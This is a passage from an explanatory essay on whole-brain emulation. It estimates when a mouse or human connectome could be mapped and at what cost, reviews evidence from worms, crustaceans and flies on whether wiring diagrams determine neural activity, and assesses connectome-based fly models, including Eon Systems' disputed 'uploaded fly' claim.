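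*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of research by Schons, Zanichelli and others, projects that the price will approach one dollar per neuron by 2030. Its threshold budgets are a billion dollars for a mouse and 100 billion for a human, or about 14 dollars per mouse neuron and a little over one dollar per human neuron. If the price instead continued to halve about every five years, it would reach the mouse threshold around 2040 and the human one around 2060.

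### Who is paying

Public agencies and charities pay for most of the work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Wellcome and the UK's Medical Research Council helped fund the male fly map, and Google contributed researchers and software. The US National Institutes of Health and more than a dozen other funders supported the 2026 female map. E11 Bio depends on philanthropy.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) mentions recently launched projects that eventually aim to map a whole mouse brain. They have started with much smaller pieces. Google and its partners are mapping a small part of a mouse brain, which they compare to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when laboratories sequenced a small portion of the genome while improving their methods.

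The newest large grant, a five-year, $19 million award from the US National Science Foundation, will pay for imaging many smaller samples rather than one very large one. The University of Vermont announced the award in September 2026 and shares it with the University of California San Diego, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly brain, leads the project. He will image samples for researchers who don't have the necessary microscopes, and does not want to look for another "Mount Everest" to map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The pilot projects include the eyes of sharks and other animals, and single-celled organisms.

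This makes sense for biology, because biologists often learn more from comparing many animals than from one enormous map. It also means forecasters should not assume that all the people best able to map a mouse brain will try. In any case, $19 million would cover less than a fifth of even Schons's estimate.

### Twenty doublings

A simple way to forecast when laboratories could map a human brain is to count how many times mapping capacity, the volume a project can image and trace with a given budget in a given time, would have to double. Going from one cubic millimetre to 1.2 million takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. If capacity doubled every year from 2025, when the MICrONS project published its cubic millimetre, laboratories could map a human brain in about 2045. If it doubled every two years, they could do so in about 2065. A mouse brain needs only nine doublings,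 which gives 2034 or 2043 at the same rates.

Both rates are faster than the historical rate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that neuroscientists' ability to gather data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling every 4.3 years. The largest complete connectome has grown at the same pace, from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in 2025. At that rate, a complete human connectome would not be finished until about 2110.

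| Basis | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome (2023) | Up to 17 years, so by about 2040 | No date |
| Payne (2024) | About 2029 | No date |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | About five years, so around 2030 | No date for the map |
| Capacity doubles every year | 2034 | 2045 |
| Capacity doubles every two years | 2043 | 2065 |
| Capacity grows fivefold per decade | 2064 | about 2110 |

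Starting from the cubic millimetre overstates progress, because proofreaders have finished only a small part of it. Starting from the fly brain, which is complete but 25 times smaller, adds between four and five doublings.

On the other hand, a budget 1,000 times larger would buy 1,000 times as many microscopes and computers, replacing ten of the twenty doublings. Capacity could also improve suddenly. If software made human proofreading unnecessary, the main cost would disappear within a few years, and the historical rate would be a poor guide. Progress in AI makes this more likely than it was when Wellcome made its estimate. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) already provides over 716,000 expert proofreading decisions, from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, for training such software.

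It seems reasonable to expect a map of a whole mouse brain between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s, at a cost of several hundred million to a few billion dollars. The map could come sooner if E11 Bio's plan works, or much later if nobody pays for it.

Mapping a human brain would almost certainly require software that needs no human proofreaders. At PATHFINDER's present rate, proofreading one would take nearly nine million person-years. Scaling up Schons's cost figure for a mouse brain by volume gives about 240 billion dollars, and scaling up Wellcome's gives at least 17 trillion. Cutting the tissue would also be difficult, because a brain 15 centimetres long would yield almost four million slices 40 nanometres thick, each far larger than any that laboratories now cut for this purpose. No laboratory has started such a project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that governments, philanthropists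 and companies might form a coalition, with at least 10 billion dollars, to emulate a human brain "in about a decade or more".

The second premise is therefore much safer for people who want to learn the brain's principles than for people who want to copy a brain. Mapping one cubic millimetre from each of 250 cortical regions would take eight doublings, which would be complete in 2033 at one doubling a year or 2041 at one every two years. The blocks could come from different brains, and no one would have to trace axons between them. Copying a human brain requires a map of the whole organ, which laboratories are unlikely to produce before the middle of the century unless software improves and budgets grow far faster than they have so far.

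## Whether wiring determines activity

The third premise is that a complete, error-free scan of a brain would capture enough to determine how its neurons behave. This could mean that the connectome, or wiring diagram, is enough by itself, or that a richer structural scan would be, perhaps one that also shows molecules. Experiments on worms and crustaceans are strong evidence against the claim about wiring alone, but they have much less bearing on the claim about a richer scan.

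### What a wiring diagram leaves out

To turn a connectome into a running model, modelers have to decide how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, and how that cell responds.

Modellers often use the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. This can be badly wrong, because synapses differ in how much they change the receiving cell's voltage, and a model with the wrong strengths will send activity along the wrong routes. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly one neuron affected another in connected pairs in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the synapses between them with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, and the relationship was roughly linear. Mappers can therefore estimate strength from synapse size in images they already have. But the experiment covered one kind of excitatory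 connection in one area of mouse cortex, so the same conversion may not hold for inhibitory synapses or other cell types.

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on both the transmitter and the receptor. Acetylcholine excites many cells, but the worm neuron OLL has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, which inhibits the cell. A model that assumed acetylcholine always excites would mistake this inhibition for excitation. Receptors also affect how long a signal lasts, which can change the order in which neurons fire.

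Molecular labels could show many of these receptors and settle the simpler cases, but not all of them, because some neurons release several transmitters with opposite effects. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mention a worm neuron that has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner through the transmitter glutamate, but excites that partner in the living animal because it also sends a peptide signal.

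Electron microscope images also don't show ion channels, the protein pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. A neuron's mixture of channels helps determine whether it fires steadily, fires in bursts, or keeps firing after its input has stopped. Two neurons with identical inputs can therefore produce different outputs, and a model that treats them alike will mispredict at least one.

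Electron microscopists often miss electrical synapses, which are among the brain's fastest connections. A model that omits these synapses may treat two cells as unconnected when current flows directly between them.

Over seconds, minutes or hours, neuromodulators can silence a synapse or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. A model with fixed settings might therefore predict neural activity correctly when an animal is hungry but not after it has eaten.

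Some omissions are partly the modeller's choice. Many models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, but certain cells in the retina carry out separate computations in different branches of their dendrites, which a point can't do. A structural scan shows the branches and the position of each synapse, but not the channels that shape signals along the way. It also shows glia, which clear away transmitters and regulate the ions around neurons. Modellers usually leave glia out, and nobody knows how much error this causes. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) includes glia among the factors a connectome does not cover.

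### The same wiring with a different gain

Even one missing number can change what a circuit does. Take two neurons that inhibit each other. Each receives a steady input of 10 from outside, and each unit of firing in one neuron removes one unit of input from the other. A neuron's gain, g, is its firing rate per unit of remaining input. Since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, the two rates are:

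r₁ = g × max(0, 10 − r₂)

r₂ = g × max(0, 10 − r₁)

If the gain is 0.5 and both neurons fire at the same rate r, then r = 0.5 × (10 − r), so r is about 3.33. This balance is stable. If something raises the first neuron's rate by 0.1, the second neuron's rate falls by 0.05, which supports an increase of only 0.025 in the first, so the disturbance dies away.

With a gain of 2, the neurons still have a balanced state, at 6.67, but it is unstable. Raising the first neuron by 0.1 lowers the second by 0.2, which raises the first by 0.4. The difference grows until the first neuron fires at 20 and the second is silent. The silent neuron can't recover, because the other's inhibition cancels all its input. If the second neuron had been raised instead, it would have ended up firing at 20 and the first would have gone silent. Small differences between the neurons start to grow once the gain exceeds 1.

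At low gain, the circuit evens out differences between its neurons, while at high gain one neuron ends up firing and keeps firing. A connectome would look the same in both cases, because gain depends largely on ion channels. Even someone who knew that the gain was 2 could not tell from the wiring which neuron was firing, since that depends on what happened earlier.

More realistic models of the same circuit show even more variety. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, simulated about 10.3 million versions of a pair of mutually inhibiting neurons that helps time a leech's heartbeat. They varied eight parameters, which set the strengths of the synapses and of the currents across each cell's membrane. They sorted the results into ten groups, including pairs that fell silent, fired steadily, or contained two cells that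 behaved differently.

Experimenters have also built such a pair from living cells. They took two normally unconnected neurons from a crustacean and used a computer to inject currents that imitated mutual inhibition. The cells then fired alternately. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses altered the rhythm considerably, and so did changing a single membrane current in the neurons while leaving the synapses alone.

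A defender of the premise can reply that laboratory studies of each type of neuron, which Kurzweil also relied on, would supply the gain. The scan would then only need to show each cell's type, and a cell's shape is often a good clue to that. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) used electrical measurements for each cell type in a model of about 67,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex. However, they also trained the model on recordings of activity, so their results do not show how well the cell-type measurements would work without those recordings.

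The reply depends on how similar neurons of one type are. Crustaceans are good for checking this because an experimenter can find the same neuron in different individuals.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

A cluster of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order, about once every second and a half in lobsters. Biologists have known the wiring for decades. The strength of a given membrane current in the same neuron varies severalfold from animal to animal, but the rhythm varies much less. Bucher, Prinz and Marder (2005), in *Animal-to-Animal Variability in Motor Pattern Production in Adults and during Growth*, recorded the rhythm from 99 adult lobsters and 12 juveniles. The relative timing of the groups was very similar in young and old animals, although the neurons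 grow considerably as lobsters mature.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a computer model to find out how precisely this circuit's settings have to match. The model had three neurons, one for each group, and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. They also used five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels. There were 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths and 150 combinations of neurons, and they simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

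About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, comparing 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the gaps between bursts, with the ranges they had measured in real lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 features fell within those ranges. These circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from zero to full strength. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

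Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when circuits with different internal settings produce the same activity. It also occurs in other models. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes simpler models of the same rhythm, which all fired in the same sequence although seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the permitted values. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate Gyrus Networks* (2025) compares models of part of the hippocampus. Four of them had similar activity and were about equally good at telling similar inputs apart, but their synaptic strengths were very different, and in one a whole class of neurons never fired.

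Degeneracy may sound like bad news for anyone who wants to get activity from wiring, but in one way it helps. If many settings work, a modeller does not have to measure each of them exactly. The more damaging result is that circuits with identical synapses behaved differently. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits that share all seven synaptic strengths and differ only in their neurons:

- in one, a single neuron fires steadily and the other two are silent;
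- in another, the bursts are irregular;
- in another, one neuron misses every other cycle;
- in another, the neurons fire in the wrong order;
- in the last, the circuit produces a normal rhythm.

A connectome that gave the exact strength of every synapse could not have told them apart.

Degeneracy also helps less than one might hope, because nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed the stricter test. The settings have to suit each other. A strong synapse may be harmless when a circuit's neurons have one mixture of channels but ruinous when they have another. A modeller who averages each setting across many animals could therefore end up with a combination that no healthy animal has. This is a problem for the proposal to fill in the gaps by cell type, which relies on such averages.

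Circuits may also be more sensitive to the settings that a scan misses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used a modified version of the model to test 100 circuits with different settings but similar outputs. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses, which mappers can see, better than changes to the neurons' own currents, which they can't.

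Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether the simulations by Prinz and colleagues show how real circuits vary. The objection is reasonable for conclusions about lobsters, since real animals may use only a small part of the range of values that would work. If so, typical values for each cell type would be safer to use. But the objection does not affect the point about the five circuits, because their synapses were identical by design.

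All this matters less for learning how a circuit works than for copying a particular individual's circuit. A student could use any of the 452,516 successful models to learn how the pyloric rhythm arises. A copy would also have to respond as the original does when conditions change, and two circuits that produce the same rhythm might respond quite differently to the same neuromodulator.

### Measuring signals in the worm

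Researchers can test a much larger share of a nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the 1986 wiring diagram left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. The worm's neurons vary little between individuals, so experimenters can combine results from many animals.

The diagram has been very useful. Experimenters used it to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, then watched what the worm could no longer do. By 2013 they had found a function for more than 60 per cent of its types of neuron. But the diagram was a poor guide to which connections mattered. In two of the worm's responses to touch, the essential connection was not the one with the most synapses. The neurons that sense a touch on the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential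 for the worm to move away, and it receives only two chemical and two electrical synapses from them. For a touch on the head, the essential connection consists of two electrical synapses out of 58 synapses.

One *C. elegans* neuron has connections for opposite behaviours. It detects a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses make the worm move away from the source, while its electrical synapses make it more likely to join the others. A receptor for a neuropeptide can shut down the electrical route, so the behaviour depends on chemistry that the wiring diagram does not include. The maps have become more complete, but Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown.

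Randi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between wiring and activity. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light. In each of 113 worms, held still but awake, they activated one neuron about every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes and used calcium imaging to track the other neurons in the head. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, showed a reliable response. Many pairs connected by a direct synapse consistently showed no response.

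A response may travel through several cells, so Randi and colleagues could not compare their measurements directly with the list of synapses. Instead, they built a simulation from the connectome and activated the same neurons in it. They used synapse counts as connection strengths and estimated from gene activity whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger responses in the animal. Across all pairs, however, the match was very poor. R² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response.

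They then let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor. This is the most important result for the third premise. It suggests that better estimates of synaptic strength, such as those from synapse size, would not have fixed the simulation, because something else was wrong or missing.

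Signalling outside synapses was part of what was missing. Neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for much of this release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron reliably responded in ordinary worms and reliably failed to respond in mutants, so the signal between them probably travels entirely outside synapses. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but many neurons responded when the experimenters activated it, including three types for which the simulation had predicted no response.

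The 53 pairs of neurons are only 4 per cent of the 1,310 with reliable responses, but Randi and colleagues regard this as a minimum because their method misses any pair that uses both synapses and chemicals that drift between neurons. Some of these chemical signals arrived in less than a second, so a modeller can't dismiss them as slow changes of mood.

Biologists can map some of these routes from gene activity, by finding which neurons make a chemical and which have a receptor for it. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) did this for dopamine and related chemicals and for some neuropeptides, and found that most of the links lay outside the synaptic connectome. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) produced a much fuller draft map for neuropeptides. It predicted that the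 AVD neurons respond to peptides they release themselves. The worm has one AVD neuron on each side, with little or no wiring between them. If each responds to its own peptides, it should also respond to the other's. Randi and colleagues found that activating the right one does excite the left one, except in the mutants.

A map of this kind shows which cells could signal to each other, but not how much of a peptide a cell releases or when. It therefore adds possible connections whose strengths are unknown.

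The worm experiment may also make wiring look less informative than it is. The engineered worms crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their responses varied from one trial to the next. The simulation's standard assumptions about how neurons respond over time may have been wrong. There is some reason to suspect this, because the wiring should have predicted the mutants' responses well if drifting chemicals were the whole problem, and it did not. Randi and colleagues add that peptides may be less important as fast signals in mammals, because they would have further to travel in a larger brain.

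However, Randi and colleagues used the measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms, and did so more accurately than with synapse counts or the wiring-based simulation. The advantage was greatest when the predictions were based on driving a selected set of six neurons. Later models still don't match measured activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) groups the worm's neurons by their behaviour in a simulation without drifting chemicals, and reports that these groups differ meaningfully from those in the measured data.

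### Filling the gaps with a few recordings

If wiring doesn't determine all of a brain's settings, recordings of activity might determine the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons an experimenter would have to record. They used pairs of artificial networks, called the teacher and the student. The teacher stood in for a real brain, and each of its neurons had its own settings, such as gain and bias (a constant that makes the neuron more or less ready to fire). The student had the teacher's connectome but different settings.

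Beiran and Litwin-Kumar recorded the activity of some of the teacher network's neurons and adjusted the student network's settings until its corresponding neurons matched. With only a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the neurons not used in training well above chance. When they withheld the connectome, the predictions failed. The method worked in networks based on two real fly connectomes, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction.

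The number of unknowns explains part of the result. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections but only 2,000 gains and biases. The connectome specifies the connections, so the recordings have to determine only the gains and biases. Without a connectome, many different networks can fit the same partial recordings. In other simulations, researchers have found that a student network can match the recorded neurons while working by a different mechanism from the teacher's.

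The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. In the fly's direction system, a bump of activity moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns. Knowing the bump's position is enough to tell roughly what all the cells are doing, so a few recordings are very informative.

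Suppose, in the example of the two neurons that inhibit each other, that an experimenter knows the wiring and knows that both neurons have the same gain, but not what it is. If she records one neuron firing steadily at 3.33, she can calculate that the gain is 0.5 and that the other neuron is also firing at 3.33 (leaving aside the borderline case of a gain of exactly 1). If she records a rate of 20, the gain must be 2 and the other neuron must be silent. But if she records the silent neuron, she learns only that the other is firing at 10 or more, so the gain is at least 1. The theory that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar developed also estimates which neurons are more informative and should be recorded first.

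The student models had advantages that a modeller of a real brain would lack. Each student started with its teacher's connectome and followed the same kind of equations, so it lacked only a few numbers for each neuron. A real connectome contains errors, and nobody knows the right equations for real neurons so exactly. The worm's drifting chemicals add another difficulty, because adjusting a neuron's gain can't properly replace a route missing from the connectome. A model that predicts activity "well above chance" may also still be far from a copy of the brain.

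Ordinary recordings may not be enough either. Zanichelli and colleagues write that watching neurons often fails to determine a model's settings, and that experimenters also need to activate or silence particular cells and observe the effects. An experimenter can do this to a fly or a mouse before slicing its brain, but could reach only a tiny part of a human brain. Under the theory, this limit is less serious than it sounds, because what matters is the number of independent activity patterns rather than the size of the network. But the fly's direction system tracks a single angle, and nobody knows how many independent patterns a human brain produces in ordinary life.

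### Wiring alone and structure in general

These experiments don't rule out that a structural scan could determine activity. The worm simulations used a list of connections and estimated from gene activity whether each one was excitatory or inhibitory. Nobody has yet tested a scan that also shows the receptors, channels and peptides throughout one animal's nervous system. These are physical parts of the tissue, so a sufficiently detailed image of a well-preserved brain could show most of them.

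| Missing from a wiring diagram | What an electron microscope shows | What molecular labels could add |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | An estimate from synapse size | Number of receptors |
| Sign and receptor type | Clues from appearance | Transmitters and receptors |
| Ion channels and excitability | Clues to cell type from shape | Type and position of channels |
| Electrical synapses | Often too little to identify them | The proteins that form them |
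| Neuromodulators | Some of the packets that hold them | Which cells make and detect each one |
| Effects of glia | Their shape and position | The molecules they use to control their surroundings |
| Dendritic computation | Branches and positions of synapses | Channels along each branch |

The third column describes what is possible in principle. Humans have several hundred genes for ion channels alone, far more than the 20 or so proteins that one group has labelled in a single specimen. If a few dozen labels were enough to identify a neuron's type, biologists could label far fewer molecules and infer many of the others from the type. But the severalfold differences between lobsters suggest that they would often get the amounts wrong.

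A perfect picture of an ion channel would not show how quickly it opens. Biologists have to measure that in living cells, but they can measure each kind of channel once and use the result for every brain. The premise is therefore more plausible if it includes a library of these measurements along with the scan.

Preserved tissue also can't show each neuron's voltage at the moment of death, or reliably show how much of each neuromodulator was in circulation. Predicting the brain's next second of activity would require this information. It matters much less for copying the brain's abilities, because people keep their skills and memories through sleep and anaesthesia, when brain activity changes drastically.

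People looking for the brain's general principles can combine measurements from many animals and record from living neurons wherever the wiring is ambiguous. But someone copying a particular brain needs parameter values that work together in that brain, and for a human brain almost all of them would have to come from the scan.

We don't know how much molecular detail that scan would need. For Zanichelli and colleagues, a central unresolved question is which biological details a faithful emulation has to include. They recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animals, starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies. Modellers could then add one kind of detail at a time and see which ones improve their predictions. The worm is the easiest place to start because it has so few neurons. If a scan with full molecular detail could not predict a worm's activity,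 there would be little reason to expect a similar scan to work for a mouse.

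## Predictions made from wiring diagrams

Nobody has a scan with full molecular detail yet, so modellers have tried to find out how much they can predict from wiring alone. They start from a wiring diagram, guess or fit the missing settings, simulate the circuit and compare it with a living animal. Each model tests the third premise, because it shows how much modellers had to add before the circuit did anything lifelike. Most of this work is on the fruit fly, because biologists know both its wiring and what many of its neurons do.

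### A fly brain built from identical neurons

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a model of a fly's brain that added very little to the wiring diagram. They took the connections among more than 125,000 neurons, and the number of synapses in each connection, from the scan. Software predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images, and they used the transmitter to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits the cells it contacts. They gave all neurons the same electrical properties and all synapses the same strength, a value they found by trial and error (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

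The simulated neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, a standard simplification. A unit's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Excitatory input raises it, and it leaks back towards rest over about 20 milliseconds. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the unit fires and resets. Each synapse has a strength constant of 0.275 millivolts, but the input fades so quickly that one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. About 160 excitatory synapses would therefore have to act at the same moment to make a resting unit fire.

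To test the model, Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread through several synapses to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A real fly extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons in between would produce the same movement if activated without sugar. The researchers checked this in live flies with optogenetics, which uses light to switch on chosen neurons. According to *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could check agreed with experiments. Without the optogenetic checks, the figure was 84 per cent.

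Nobody had trained the model to do any of this, so its results are good evidence that connections, synapse counts and signs are enough to work out some of what a brain does. But the percentages cover only feeding and antenna cleaning.

This kind of model is also better at predicting which neurons respond than how strongly they respond. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reran the model of the original brain and stimulated the sugar neurons at 200 pulses a second, and MN9 fired about 91 times a second. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same neuron model and constant to a second fly, and MN9 fired about twice a second. *The cyborg fly* also modelled the second fly and got about half the original rate, so differences between the flies can't fully explain the gap.

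### Training the missing settings on a known task

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using a computer to fit the values the scan left out. Biologists already knew what this circuit does and had recorded from many of its cells, so the researchers had plenty of evidence to check the model against.

Lappalainen and colleagues used electron microscope scans of parts of the optic lobe, the fly's main visual area, to work out how 64 types of neuron connect. The lobe repeats much the same layout behind each facet of the eye, so they copied the local wiring across 721 columns to make a network of 45,669 neurons. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, and that the strength of a connection between any two given types is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and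 a response time for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million unknowns.

They then used backpropagation to train the network to work out how things move in film clips. A small second network computed the answer from the simulated neurons' activity at only one moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

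Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model. Together, these correctly predicted, for all 32 cell types where experiments had settled the question, whether the cells respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The models also identified the two families of cells known to detect the direction of movement, T4 and T5. Their predictions agreed with most of the measurements from 26 earlier studies.

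Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring and random settings, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark, but it predicted preferences for direction poorly. A trained model that included only which cell types connect, without the cell-by-cell layout, predicted activity poorly.

Even with both the wiring and the task, the settings were not unique. In some of the 50 versions, a cell type called T4c preferred upward movement, as it does in a real fly. In others it preferred downward movement or had no preference. The upward versions did only slightly better on the task, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. Degeneracy can therefore mislead a modeller who has the right wiring and the right task. In this case a single recording would be enough to identify the better versions,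 because those that predicted T4c's preference correctly also made correct predictions about two types of neuron that supply it.

Most of these "predictions" were of things biologists already knew, so they are a fair test of the fitted settings but a weaker test of whether anyone could have discovered what the circuit does from a scan. The models also made some new predictions, such as that a cell type called TmY3 may detect motion by a separate route. Seung (2024) relied even more heavily on wiring in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He predicted from the connections of six other cell types in the optic lobe that they help the fly recognise shapes, and left experimenters to test this.

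### When theory came before the map

Modellers can also use a theory to decide what to look for in a wiring diagram. The best example is the fly's internal compass, a ring of cells in which a bump of activity follows the fly's heading. Theorists proposed such a ring in the 1990s, in which neighbouring neurons excite each other and inhibition quietens the rest, so that a single bump persists. Experimenters filmed the bump in the fly in 2015. Detailed maps of the region later showed a ring with the kinds of connection that the theory required.

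Minnick and colleagues mention an earlier model, built from the region's known cell types, that produced the bump over a wide range of settings. If the bump depends mostly on the layout, missing settings matter less than usual. But neuroscientists had the theory and the recordings before they had the map. The compass shows that researchers can use wiring to confirm an algorithm they have already proposed, which is easier than finding a new one.

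Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) relied more on the map in a study of larval zebrafish. They traced the wiring of part of the hindbrain and looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to each other. One group controlled the eyes and another the body. Within the eye group, they found loops that theorists had long expected. Neurons in such a loop excite each other, so they can keep firing after their input stops, which lets the fish hold its eyes in position after moving them. The researchers built a model from the wiring and predicted how the neurons' firing would vary with eye position. The predictions matched calcium recordings statistically, which is a looser test than predicting each neuron's activity. Here too, the researchers already knew what holding an eye still requires.

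### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. In Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calls it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. The chief executive's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claims "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, the synapse counts, a list of which neurons excite or inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg calling the fly "a real uploaded animal".

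Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It lists many more than four ingredients. The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The visual system is from Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, which moves in a standard physics simulator.

Eon's contribution was to connect these parts in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands for the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

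| Behaviour in the video | What the connectome model supplies | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Sugar neurons activate the motor neuron MN9 | The rule that turns MN9's activity into movement |
| Cleaning the antennae | Touch neurons activate neurons that command grooming | The rule that dust activates touch neurons, and the grooming movements |
| Turning | Activity in two types of steering neuron | How sharply the fly turns, and how it moves its legs |
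| Walking forwards | Activity in one type of neuron that affects speed | How fast the fly goes, and how it moves its legs |

The brain model affects when the simulated fly eats or grooms, which way it turns and how fast it goes. Its leg movements come from controllers that programmers trained to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord handles much of the leg control, but the brain map that Eon used doesn't include it. The simulated vision had almost no effect on what the fly did. Eon had also not yet given the body an escape response, although the brain model on its own activates escape neurons when something looms.

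Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for a demonstration. But a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used only a handful and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Those choices could make the simulated fly look more or less competent without any change to the connectome.

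The 91 per cent figure almost certainly comes from Shiu's 164 checked predictions. If so, it applies to a brain model without a body, not to the fly in the video. The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour at university, could not work out what the figure meant. Some coverage gave 95 per cent instead, but according to Троицкий вариант, that number does not appear in Shiu's paper.

Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model could control a body without a model of the nerve cord, and whether it showed known signs of working memory such as the compass bump. The bump would be a good test, because experimenters have filmed it in real flies and nobody could produce it by adjusting the leg controllers. Experts The Verge consulted thought the technical account fell well short of supporting the claim, though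 it was more cautious than the social media posts. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, calls for agreed criteria of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. Other researchers had trouble checking the work. In March, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released code for the existing brain model but not for the new link to the body, and by mid-October no peer-reviewed paper had appeared.

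Eon Systems concedes much of this in its account. The company says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour, and that recovering it will probably take learning, better links to the body and more recordings.

Under the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use, Shiu's model might qualify as a crude emulation at the level of simple spiking neurons. They treat accuracy separately, so qualifying would not mean the model is accurate. The virtual fly's walking does not qualify, because its legs move for different reasons from a real fly's. Eon next hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, although no laboratory has a connectome of a whole mouse brain.

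### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A lifelike video would be weak evidence for the brain model even if the model were better linked to the body. EPFL, the Swiss university where NeuroMechFly originated, had already shown the body finding its way to an odour and avoiding obstacles. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, which walks and flies under the control of a network trained on real flies' movements.

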